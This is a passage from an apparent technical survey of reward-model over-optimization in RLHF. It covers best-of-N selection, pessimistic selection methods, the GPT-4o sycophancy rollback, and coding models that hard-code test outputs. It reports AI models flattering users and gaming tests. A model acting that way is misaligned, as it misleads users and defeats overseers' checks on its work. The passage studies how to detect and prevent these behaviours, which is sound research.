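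The comparison with ensembles is less decisive because each ensemble contained four reward models that differed only in their random seed, and Eisenstein and colleagues had already found such ensembles weaker than ones with separately pretrained members. BSPO has not yet been compared with the stronger kind. It would take less compute, though, since it needs one reward model and no extra pretraining.

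BSPO also did better than direct preference optimization, whose model won 26% of comparisons with BSPO's. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the fact that BSPO can try new combinations of supported tokens and score them with the reward model.

### The cutoff for unsupported words

A language model gives every token some positive probability, so the theoretical definition of an unsupported token, one with zero probability, would exclude nothing. BSPO instead counts a token as unsupported if its estimated probability is at most 0.0001, and sets the lowest value to −15. Results were similar for lowest values from −10 to −25, and for cutoffs from 0.0001 down to 0.000001. The gold reward improved more slowly with a cutoff of 0.001, which probably excludes some legitimate tokens, or 0.0000001, which probably admits some unfamiliar ones.

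The cutoff applies to each token separately, so it only loosely measures whether the data covers an answer. If an answer has 300 tokens, each with a probability of 0.001, every token passes, but the whole answer has a probability of 10^−900 under π_data. Another answer might have 299 very likely tokens and one with a probability of 0.00005. BSPO penalizes this answer even though it is far more probable overall. The cutoff therefore doesn't keep the coverage coefficient small, so the theory that relies on that coefficient provides little assurance.

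Longer answers are also more likely to contain a token below the cutoff. If one token in 1,000 falls below it in ordinary writing, a 300-token answer has a 26% chance of containing at least one, compared with 3% for a 30-token answer. Some answers in the accuracy test may therefore have been counted as unsupported because they were long rather than because they were strange. Ordinary PPO drove answers towards the maximum length during training.

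A limit on single tokens also can't prevent a policy from overusing a familiar pattern. The lists Eisenstein and colleagues observed made up 8% of the recorded answers, so most of the tokens in a list would count as supported. But BSPO's answers stayed moderate in length without explicit control, which suggests that the limit can restrain some such habits.

The estimate of π_data is learned, so it can be wrong on unfamiliar text. Errors are most likely when the prompt is unlike those in the reward model's data. Dai and colleagues note that the reward model may be unable to score any answer to such a prompt reliably, and they leave this case to future work.

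### How far to trust the gold model

Nearly all these results rely on a synthetic gold model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 57,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. It labeled the 30,000 comparisons used to train the proxies, then judged the answers that the policies produced. An answer that is unfamiliar to the proxy may well be unfamiliar to the gold model too. The 58.10% figure measures how often the two reward models agree on unfamiliar answers, and either could be wrong. The proxy's true accuracy is lower than this if both models overrate the same answers, but may be higher if the gold model makes mistakes the proxy doesn't share.

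The same concern applies to the gold rewards at the end of training. BSPO keeps the policy where the proxy and the gold model tend to agree, so the two scores should rise together even if neither reflects what people want. A synthetic gold model is also more consistent than human annotators. BSPO kept its advantage when Dai and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, although random flips don't reproduce people's systematic preferences.

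They therefore ran another test in which GPT-4o judged the answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback's original labels and optimized Alpaca-7B against it. The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat the starting model's.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO with the minimum of an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
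| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

Only BSPO kept improving, and its final model beat the ensemble's final model in 57% of comparisons. GPT-4o's judgments are better evidence than the synthetic gold reward, because GPT-4o didn't label any of the proxy's data for the experiment. But GPT-4o is still a substitute for human judges, and the test didn't include a KL penalty, so the claim that BSPO beats KL penalties depends on the synthetic experiments.

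## Choosing the best of many sampled answers

Best-of-N sampling returns the highest-scoring of N answers without training the language model. This rules out errors caused by a critic bootstrapping from its own estimates or a policy drifting further from its starting point with each update. If the chosen answers get worse as N grows, the selection must be the cause. Most of the experiments below also use questions with known answers, so researchers can measure true quality directly instead of relying on a gold reward model.

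### How far selection can move

Suppose no two answers have the same score, and let u be the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. For a single random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of N answers falls below a given level only if all N do, so its u has the density N·u^(N−1). This density is also the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). Averaging the logarithm of the ratio over the chosen answers gives the KL formula that Gao and colleagues used:

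KL = log N + (N − 1) · E[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 512, this is 5.24. Averaging the ratio itself gives a coverage coefficient of N²/(2N − 1), or about 256. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that both figures are upper limits under mild assumptions. The ratio never exceeds N.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which many papers had treated as exact, can be far too high. If a model has only two equally likely answers, best-of-N can at most always return the better one, so the KL divergence stays below log 2, or about 0.69, however large N is. The formula is accurate when the N samples rarely include the same answer twice. At N = 512, it is nearly exact if even the most likely answer has a probability far below 1 in 500,000.

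### Why extra samples eventually hurt

Beyond some N, further samples can make the chosen answers worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this inference-time reward hacking. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues explain why it happens.

They measure regret relative to a comparison policy, which need not be the best one. Let C be the comparison policy's coverage coefficient, ε² the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's answers, and R_max the largest possible reward. If N is large enough, the regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

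R_max · C · log(R_max/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

The first term reflects the risk that none of the N samples is as good as the comparison policy's answers, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term comes from the coverage inequality. Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely as it is in a single sample, so its own coverage coefficient is at most N, and the average reward error on its choices is at most √(N · ε²).

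Suppose R_max is 1, C is 10 and ε is 0.01. Leaving out the constant, the sum is lowest at about N = 440, where it equals 0.31. At N = 10,000 it is about 1, which guarantees nothing. These are upper bounds, but Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the regret grows in proportion to √(N · ε²), apart from logarithmic factors.

As the opening section noted, no method can guarantee a regret below √(C · ε²)/4. A simple case shows where this rate comes from. Suppose a reward model gives every answer the same score, and this score is correct except on a group of answers with total probability 1/C under the reference, whose true reward is ε√C higher. The mean squared error is then ε². A policy that gives only answers from this group has a coverage coefficient of C and earns ε√C more than the scores suggest. With C = 25 and ε = 0.1, the group makes up 4% of the reference's answers, and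 their true reward is 0.5 higher than their score. The scores don't reveal which 4% it is, so for any method there is some such group that it chooses at most 4% of the time.

Even with the best choice of N, best-of-N can have much higher regret than this limit. For every N, there is a case where its regret is of order ε^(2/3), although C is small and the limit is of order ε. If ε is 0.001, that is roughly 0.01 instead of 0.001. This happens because N controls both how widely the method searches and how far it can stray from the reference model, so a developer can't search more widely without also exposing the choice to more errors.

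Best-of-N does better when the comparison policy raises the probability of every answer it favors by a similar factor. This is usually the case when answers are simply right or wrong. If a model is right 20% of the time, a policy that gives only the model's right answers makes each of them five times as likely, so the largest and average ratios are both 5. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N then comes close to the limit.

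### Limiting how much a high score can count

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses a separate setting, β, to control how cautious the selection is. It aims to return answers with the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max( 0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β )

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This distribution maximizes the average proxy reward minus β(C − 1)/2, so it applies the same kind of chi-squared penalty as χPO, but when choosing an answer instead of during training. The algorithm has three steps:

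1. Sample N answers, score them, and find the λ for which the weights max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) average 1.
2. Go through sampled answers one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. An answer with the maximum possible reward would always be accepted.
3. Return the first accepted answer. If the algorithm accepts none, it returns one extra random sample. In the experiments, it fell back on best-of-N instead.

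Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, 900 score 0.2, 99 score 0.6 and one scores 1.0, the maximum. With β = 0.02, λ is 0.404. Each answer at 0.2 gets a weight of zero, each at 0.6 gets 9.8, and the top answer gets 29.8. The algorithm returns the top answer 3% of the time and one of the answers at 0.6 the other 97%. If the top answer is actually worthless and the other scores are correct, the algorithm's average true reward is 0.58, while best-of-1,000 would return the worthless answer.

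A KL penalty with the same β would not help here, because it would give the top answer about 500 million times the weight of an answer scoring 0.6. InferenceTimePessimism's weights grow only in proportion to how far the score exceeds λ. This also keeps the number of samples it needs roughly proportional to R_max/β, while sampling from the KL-penalized policy in the same way could take a number exponential in R_max/β.

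Once N is large enough for a given β, the regret is at most a constant times

√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β

N doesn't appear in the guarantee, so drawing more samples can't weaken it. The best choice is β = ε/√C, which makes all three terms equal to √(C · ε²) and matches the best guarantee any method can have, up to a constant factor. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, each term is about 0.03. A developer won't know C or ε, so they have to find a good β by trial. Huang and colleagues note that the guarantee only sets a floor, so accuracy that starts above it may still fall as N grows.

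### Weak and strong reward models

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), and college-level mathematics and chemistry questions. They generated about 20,000 answers per question, then repeatedly drew subsamples from them. The table shows results for Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, with N = 8,192. Each figure is the percentage change in accuracy relative to the model's ordinary answers.

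| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, InferenceTimePessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −12.1% | +4.2% | −20.1% | +10.3% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +22.5% | +25.4% | +47.5% | +46.2% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +58.3% | +57.3% | +133.1% | +129.6% |
| ArmoRM (8 billion) | +63.7% | +53.2% | +102.1% | +91.4% |

With the weakest reward model, choosing the best of 8,192 answers was worse than taking one at random, while InferenceTimePessimism was slightly better than random. With ArmoRM, InferenceTimePessimism was clearly less accurate than best-of-N on GSM8K, but on MATH the difference was within the margin of error. The comparison favors InferenceTimePessimism because the table uses its best β but a fixed N for best-of-N. When Huang and colleagues also tuned N, the two methods performed similarly, as the theory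 predicts for answers that are either right or wrong.

They also looked at ArmoRM's scores for answers to one GSM8K question. No wrong answer scored as high as the best right one, so sampling more answers could only help. They acknowledge that their method may be too conservative when a reward model already gives bad answers low scores.

### Average reward or win rate

The case against best-of-N also depends on how one measures success. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure it by win rate, the probability that the chosen answer is better than one from the reference model. They measure the reward model's error similarly, as the share of pairs of ordinary answers that it ranks wrongly. Block also co-wrote the paper that introduced InferenceTimePessimism.

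Measured by win rate, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The cases where it does poorly on average reward involve rare answers that are much better than the rest. Missing such an answer lowers average reward a lot but hardly changes the win rate, because a narrow win counts as much as a huge one. Sriraman and Block argue that win rates are closer to how people train and evaluate reward models, since annotators usually compare answers and never assign them a true numerical reward.

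Best-of-N still over-optimizes under this measure if N is too large. Sriraman and Block's remedy is simpler than InferenceTimePessimism. The developer chooses a number M, samples N answers, and returns a random one from the N/M with the highest scores. With N = 512 and M = 16, the answer comes from the top 32. In the limit of large N, no answer becomes more than M times as likely as before, so the damage from ranking errors is at most proportional to M, however many samples the developer draws. They prove that the chi-squared method can do worse than this rule on win rate by any factor, even with the best β.

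Average reward is still the more relevant measure for a task where one exceptional answer is worth far more than many slightly better ones. Choosing M, like choosing β, requires knowing roughly how reliable the reward model is.

### Penalizing answers with unfamiliar features

InferenceTimePessimism and the top-N/M rule both look only at scores. If a sensible answer and a strange one have the same score, each is equally likely to be chosen. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead try to detect which answers are strange and lower their scores. Their method, called caution, works as follows:

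1. Take the reward model's internal features for an answer, meaning the numbers that one of its middle layers computes from the text.
2. Train a small second network to predict these features, using only ordinary answers from the language model.
3. For each new answer, measure the squared error α(y) of the prediction, and choose the answer with the highest r̂(y) − λ·α(y).

The small network should predict well on answers like those it learned from and badly on others. This reverses a technique from online reinforcement learning, where researchers encourage exploration by rewarding an agent for reaching states that a network predicts poorly. Best-of-N gets no feedback on the answers it chooses, so here the network's prediction error serves as an uncertainty penalty.

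Yu and colleagues trained the small network on answers to GSM8K's training questions, without labels showing which were correct. The language model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the main reward model was from OASST. They tested the method on GSM8K's test questions, a harder set of mathematics problems called MATH-500, and a collection of difficult reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard. The first figure in each cell is the highest accuracy at any N from 1 to 512, and the second is the accuracy at N = 512.

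| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty nearly removed the decline in accuracy and also raised the peak, whereas InferenceTimePessimism had mostly prevented declines without beating a well-tuned best-of-N. The penalty's exact strength mattered little as long as it was fairly high. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues varied its weight from 0 (reward model only) to 1 (penalty only). Accuracy at N = 512 was 72.5% at a weight of 0.2, 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8.

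The choice of features mattered much more. When the small network had to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Larger predictors had about half the error of smaller ones on familiar answers but gave slightly lower final accuracy. Yu and colleagues suggest that a predictor that is too accurate also reconstructs the features of unfamiliar answers, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

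### When the reward model made things worse

On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, selecting answers by the penalty alone worked better than combining it with the reward model's scores. At N = 512 on BIG-Bench Hard, adding those scores halved accuracy, from 22.1% to 11.0%. This is awkward for a method meant to make a reward model safe to optimize, because the penalty alone selects the most typical answer without estimating its quality.

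Accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% as N grew, so the highest scores favored wrong answers. Uninformative scores would have kept accuracy flat, because a random choice among 512 answers is as good as a single sample. The peak figures include N = 1, where selection has no effect, so a single answer was right at most about 17% of the time. Selecting by the penalty alone reached 22.1%, which shows that typicality did carry information.

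Even on GSM8K, the penalty alone scored 80.3% at N = 512, and the reward model's scores added only 0.8 points. Typicality therefore seems to account for most of the method's success on all three benchmarks. The reward model still contributed indirectly, even where its scores didn't help, because the penalty depended on its internal features and worked poorly with random ones.

The penalty probably responded partly to formatting. The GSM8K prompt included an instruction to put the final number at the end after a special marker. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a long, wrong answer that ignored this instruction ranked first out of 1,000 by reward and 996th with the penalty. In another example, a short, correct and properly formatted answer ranked 976th by reward and first with the penalty. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most answers contain the right number, but some don't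 follow the format, and the penalty filters these out.

This could also explain why a network trained on school mathematics helped on BIG-Bench Hard. An answer that resembles a GSM8K solution is likely to contain brief reasoning followed by a clearly marked result, whatever the subject. No baseline in the paper simply discards badly formatted answers and then picks by reward, so the results don't show how much the penalty detects beyond bad formatting.

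The results only partly support the comparison with offline learning. They show that a reward model can become a worse guide as selection gets stronger, and that staying close to familiar answers helps. But typical answers may be right more often for reasons unrelated to the reward model, in which case preferring them would help even if the reward model were equally unreliable everywhere. A more direct test would be whether the reward model ranks answers less accurately when the penalty is high. Dai and colleagues checked this for answers with unsupported tokens and found a clear difference.

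### Is distribution-level pessimism too cautious?

Yu and colleagues object that methods such as InferenceTimePessimism restrict the whole distribution of chosen answers. The restriction is the same whether the reward model is right or wrong about an unusual answer, so it also blocks answers that are unusual because they are better. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the theory, which guards against the most harmful pattern of errors possible for a given mean squared error. Real reward models may make less harmful errors, and a penalty on individual answers can take advantage of this. The ArmoRM result on GSM8K supports the objection, since distribution-level caution reduced accuracy there when there was little to protect against.

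In the same table, InferenceTimePessimism lost 10.5 points on GSM8K relative to best-of-N with the strongest reward model but gained 16.3 with the weakest. A developer who doesn't know how good the reward model is may reasonably accept that trade.

Distribution-level caution also doesn't depend on recognizing bad answers. Suppose a reward model overrates a confident, well-formatted answer that contains a subtle mistake. The small network may predict that answer's features well, in which case the small network's caution does nothing to stop best-of-N from returning the answer every time. InferenceTimePessimism still limits how often it returns that answer, because its guarantee covers any pattern of errors with a given average size.

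The guarantee for caution is much narrower. Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-N in a model where answers have normally distributed features and the reward model weights some features correctly but wrongly gives weight to others. If the two kinds affect the score equally, best-of-N achieves 71% of the best possible true reward. With the penalty, this share approaches 100% as N grows. But best-of-N's true reward keeps rising with N in this model, which is regressional Goodhart, so the theorem doesn't explain the declines on the benchmarks. The theorem also assumes that the small network predicts a random target, which worked far less well in the experiments.

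A penalty on unfamiliar features can also be too cautious, because it lowers the score of an unusual solution even when that solution is the best one. The three benchmarks hardly test this, because they check only the final answer and a conventional solution earns full marks. The penalty is also compatible with chi-squared selection. When Yu and colleagues combined the two on GSM8K, the results were about as stable as with the penalty alone.

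## The GPT-4o sycophancy episode: errors inside the training data

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered its users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. It praised weak ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and fueled people's anger and doubts. Flattery is common in ordinary conversation, and people may reward it. If they do, a reward model can predict its data accurately and still steer a language model toward worse answers. That could look like over-optimization, as this episode does, since the measurements improved while the answers got worse.

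### What OpenAI established and what it conjectured

In the week of the withdrawal, OpenAI wrote in a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined changes to memory, data freshness and the use of feedback. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

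Offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks didn't test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' response. It released the update on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

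OpenAI could establish these events from its own records, but it was more tentative about the cause. It believed that the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account includes the weights of the reward signals or a comparison with a model trained without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

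*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. Three said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss its sycophancy, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The versions that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called too sycophantic included the restored one from March, so a reward introduced in April can't be the whole explanation.

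### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Let r be the quality that developers want, h the approval that users would actually give, and r̂ the reward model's prediction of that approval. The total error has two parts:

r̂ − r = (r̂ − h) + (h − r)

The first part is prediction error, which the coverage bound limits. The second is the gap between approval and quality. More ratings from the same users won't reduce this gap, which exists even if the policy stays within the training data.

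Suppose a model flatters the user in 20% of its answers, users' approval adds 0.5 to the reward for a flattering answer, and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.25. The best policy multiplies the odds of flattery by e², or about 7.4, which raises the share of flattering answers to 65%. But the coverage coefficient is only 2.3, so the average prediction error on the new policy's answers is at most 1.5 times the root-mean-square error on the original model's answers. Even a policy that always flattered, but chose among flattering answers with the same relative frequencies as the original model, would have a coefficient of only 5.

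### Would the offline remedies have raised an alarm?

A support constraint would probably have missed the problem. Praise and agreement are common in chatbot conversations, so the ratings would have covered many flattering answers. A reply that praises a terrible plan in every sentence might be rare as a whole, but a constraint applied to each word separately, like the one in Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization, would still allow it.

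Disagreement within an ensemble would not have helped much either, because reward models trained on the same ratings would all learn that flattery earns approval. Earlier ensembles sometimes shared errors on unfamiliar answers, but here the models' predictions would match because they fit the ratings accurately. Adding more ratings would make the predictions even more similar.

Comparing rewards from different sources is more promising. If OpenAI is right that its primary signal had restrained sycophancy, then two of its signals conflicted over flattery, and adding them up hid the conflict. Suppose a candid answer scores 2 on both the primary signal and user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 1 on the primary signal and 4 on user feedback. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer wins by 2.0 to 1.6. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 2.5 to 2.0. Using the lower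 of each answer's two scores would keep the candid answer ahead, provided the signals' scales are comparable.

Using a lower bound on the reward could have made the sycophancy worse. In the simplest case that Jin and colleagues analysed, the deduction is 1/√(N + 1) for N ratings. A type of flattering answer with a million ratings would lose 0.001, while a type of blunt correction with 100 ratings would lose about 0.1. Pessimism would then favor the flattery, because there is little doubt in the data that users like it. A KL penalty would only have slowed the shift toward flattery, as it only slowed the 2019 chatbot's shift toward constant questions.

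A direct test for sycophancy could have caught the problem, and OpenAI later added such tests to its launch process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

### Do people reward flattery?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace how a bias in people's ratings reaches the finished model. They assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimization under a KL penalty, which rules out extrapolation error. Weak optimization makes a model agree with a user's false belief more often if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. When the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, this happens if the raters' log-odds of preferring agreement to correction are positive on average.

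Optimization can reduce agreement even when raters usually choose the agreeing answer. If raters choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. Because this average is negative, a little optimization would reduce agreement.

Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On about 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers earned more reward on average. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The theory would predict this, but the experiment doesn't show where the bias in the rewards came from, because no people judged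 the same answers.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models favored vague or jargon-filled answers far more often than people did, which suggests prediction error. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, roughly half the time, but disagreed with the majority of people on about 41% of pairs. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose flattery 75% to 85% of the time, so an automated judge can add a bias that people don't share.

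Other evidence suggests that human raters only weakly prefer validation. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public datasets and separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. This gap was often largest where the user was right, but on false moral or interpersonal claims it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The preference for agreement seems to depend heavily on who gives the ratings and in what setting.

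Thumbs-up ratings in a chatbot differ from all three datasets because users usually rate a single answer to their own message. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback from the person who wrote the prompt produces more sycophancy, because that person may believe a mistake the prompt contains. Chatbot Arena's votes also come from users judging answers to their own prompts. Its result on false moral claims fits the conjecture, but the datasets differ in other ways too.

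Flattery can also coincide with good ratings without causing them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained models to predict users' reactions to its social chatbots. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and compliments are common. A model trained on these ratings therefore learned to score flattery highly, even though users may just have been pleased with the conversation. Nie and colleagues compare the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy. They used thumbs-up predictions only to help select training examples, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

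Sycophancy can also come from grading instructions and from information about the user in the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. Training a small model to satisfy these instructions produced unwarranted agreement in 39.9% of answers, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favored the opposite values. In a separate test of 14 finished models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised unwarranted agreement by 7 points on average. This makes memory a plausible contributor to the GPT-4o episode, but the profiles were synthetic and the test doesn't show what happened in ChatGPT.

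Addressing these causes means changing what the reward measures. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false claims, which is to deduct reward for each such agreement. In the earlier example, where flattery earned 0.5 extra reward, the deduction would be 0.5. This correction requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a model might learn to exploit the detector's errors. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) proposes building the reward from explicit criteria, so that developers can see how much sycophancy contributes and prevent it from counting in an answer's favor.

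### Could extrapolation have contributed?

Strong optimization may also have pushed GPT-4o's answers beyond the range of the rated ones. Lambert's *Lecture 9* gives an example in which a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and GPT-4o's reply called this "incredibly powerful". Few rated conversations may have contained anything similar, and a reward model that had learned to score mild praise highly could have extrapolated high scores to this reply. Lambert suspects that reinforcement learning raises whichever reward is easiest to raise, which could explain how one added signal overpowered the others. That explanation works whether or not the answers resembled the rated ones.

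A reward model can make subtler prediction errors on familiar text. Ratings that rightly favor agreement with true claims may teach it that agreement is good in general, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out. The model would then overrate agreement with false claims even if the raters disliked such agreement. More ratings of answers to false claims could correct the mistake.

The most direct way to tell the explanations apart would be to collect users' ratings of the updated model's answers and compare them with the reward model's predictions at each level of flattery. If users approved of extreme flattery as much as predicted, the prediction was sound and the goal was wrong. If their approval fell short of the predictions as flattery increased, extrapolation error contributed. Timing would also help, because a bias in the ratings should increase flattery from the start of training, whereas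 extrapolation error would more likely appear after the policy had moved some distance from its starting point.

The A/B test was a rough version of the first comparison, and it favors the explanation that users rewarded what the model was doing. The results were different for version 12, a failed update to Meta's chatbots. A reward model trained on user conversations scored the new answers higher 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In a test with real users, a measure of how deeply they engaged fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot into a region where the reward model was unreliable. Disagreement between reward models gave a warning in that case and users' behavior confirmed it, whereas the users in the GPT-4o test liked the result.

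This evidence is inconclusive. The A/B test included few users and used only aggregate measures, and many people complained once everyone had the update. OpenAI has not published how the thumbs-up rate changed after launch, so extrapolation could still explain the most extreme answers.

### When a program gives the reward

A proxy can also fail even if it isn't learned. Developers often reward coding models for writing programs that pass a set of tests. Suppose three tests check whether a function sorts a list correctly. A program that stores the three expected outputs passes them all without sorting anything. Its outputs do match the expected ones, so rerunning the tests would give the same result. Because the score isn't learned, there is no training data for the program to fall outside of and no uncertainty to penalize. Shapira and colleagues call such cases specification failures.

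*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) counts passing the tests without solving the task, for example by storing the answers, as a reward hack. It also uses benchmarks with flawed tests and instructs models to stop and report the flaw instead of writing code to pass them. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) recorded suspicious behavior by eight leading coding models on 18 of 20 tasks, and more models tended to behave suspiciously on harder tasks. Not every flagged action was cheating. For example, inspecting the machine's configuration was reasonable in a task that required repairing a build system. In a separate baseline, the paper concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users reported in earlier ones.

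Staying close to a base model can still help here, because passing the tests may be a good sign of correctness among the programs the model normally writes. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound covers hand-written rewards for this reason. But staying close offers little protection if the base model already writes code just to pass the tests. Testing the sorting function on a fourth list that the model has never seen would expose the stored answers.

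## How pretrained language models differ from the offline setting

An offline agent such as the Hopper controller learns only from its dataset. A language model can write competent answers before anyone optimizes it against a reward model, and it can generate new ones at any time. Its reward model has also learned about language from far more text than people have judged. Some problems of offline learning therefore disappear for language models and others become milder, so a remedy that was necessary for the Hopper controller may be unnecessary or even harmful for a chatbot.

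### Known transitions and one reward per answer

Physics determines a robot's next state after it moves, and an offline dataset records the results of only the movements it contains. For a language model, the next state is just the existing text plus the word it picks. Sun (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* that RLHF therefore avoids much of the difficulty of offline learning, because the model can write as many new answers as training requires and the algorithm always knows which text each choice leads to.

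Sun supports this with two bounds from research on imitation. Suppose a learner copies an expert and errs with probability ε at each step in situations the expert visited. One mistake can lead to an unfamiliar situation where the learner makes more, so the expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow in proportion to T²ε. If the learner instead practises in situations it reaches itself, with an expert showing it the right action there, the number grows only in proportion to Tε. With T = 300 and ε = 0.0001, T²ε is 9 and Tε is 0.03.

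In RLHF, though, new answers are scored by a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons, not by an expert. Knowing the next state removes errors in predicting what an action leads to, but not errors in estimating how good the result is.

The timing of the reward also helps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that the reward model usually scores only the finished answer, while the KL penalty applies to each word. An algorithm can therefore credit every word with the final score and never bootstrap. GRPO does this by sampling a group of answers to each prompt, subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and dividing by the standard deviation. If one answer in four gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, each word is assigned a value of 1.73 in the successful answer and −0.58 in the others. PPO does train a critic, but on fresh answers, so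 training soon corrects the critic when it overestimates the scores that follow a word.

Some of the offline problem returns when a language model works as an agent. If it sends a command to a computer or a message to a person, the next state includes a reply that it can't work out in advance. When the commands run in a sandbox during training, the agent still observes the reply, as the Atari agents observed the effects of their moves. With only recorded sessions, nobody knows what would have followed a command that isn't in the records, as with Hopper. A single final reward is also less informative when it covers hundreds of steps, so developers may train a critic to judge intermediate steps. A critic that bootstraps from recorded sessions can spread its errors as Hopper's did.

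### Support as a matter of degree

The last layer of a language model always produces probabilities above zero, so every possible answer is in its support. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) build on this fact in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*. If rewards lie between 0 and R and the KL penalty has weight β, the best policy changes no answer's probability by more than a factor of e^(R/β), which is also an upper limit on its coverage coefficient. With R = 1, the limit is 7.4 for β = 0.5 and 485 million for β = 0.05, so the guarantee of finite coverage is not always useful.

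They also prove that a nearly optimal policy must give reasonable probability to the answers that the best policy would give. Let C* be the average of π*(y)/π(y) over answers from the best policy π*, and let the gap be how much less penalized true reward π earns than π*. Then

C* ≤ 1 + κ · gap/β, where κ = (x − 1)²/(x − 1 − log x) and x = e^(2R/β)

With R = 1, β = 0.5 and a gap of 0.01, C* is at most about 2.2. Without a penalty, C* has no such limit, because a policy that always gives one good answer can earn almost as much as one that always gives a slightly better answer. The first policy's samples would never include the better answer.

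This is encouraging for developers who collect fresh labels, since a good model's answers should include much of what a better model would produce. But the result depends heavily on a strong penalty. With β = 0.1, the same gap allows a C* of nearly 50 million. A tiny positive probability is also of little practical use, because developers can't label an answer that never appears in the samples.

### The reference policy and the reward model's data

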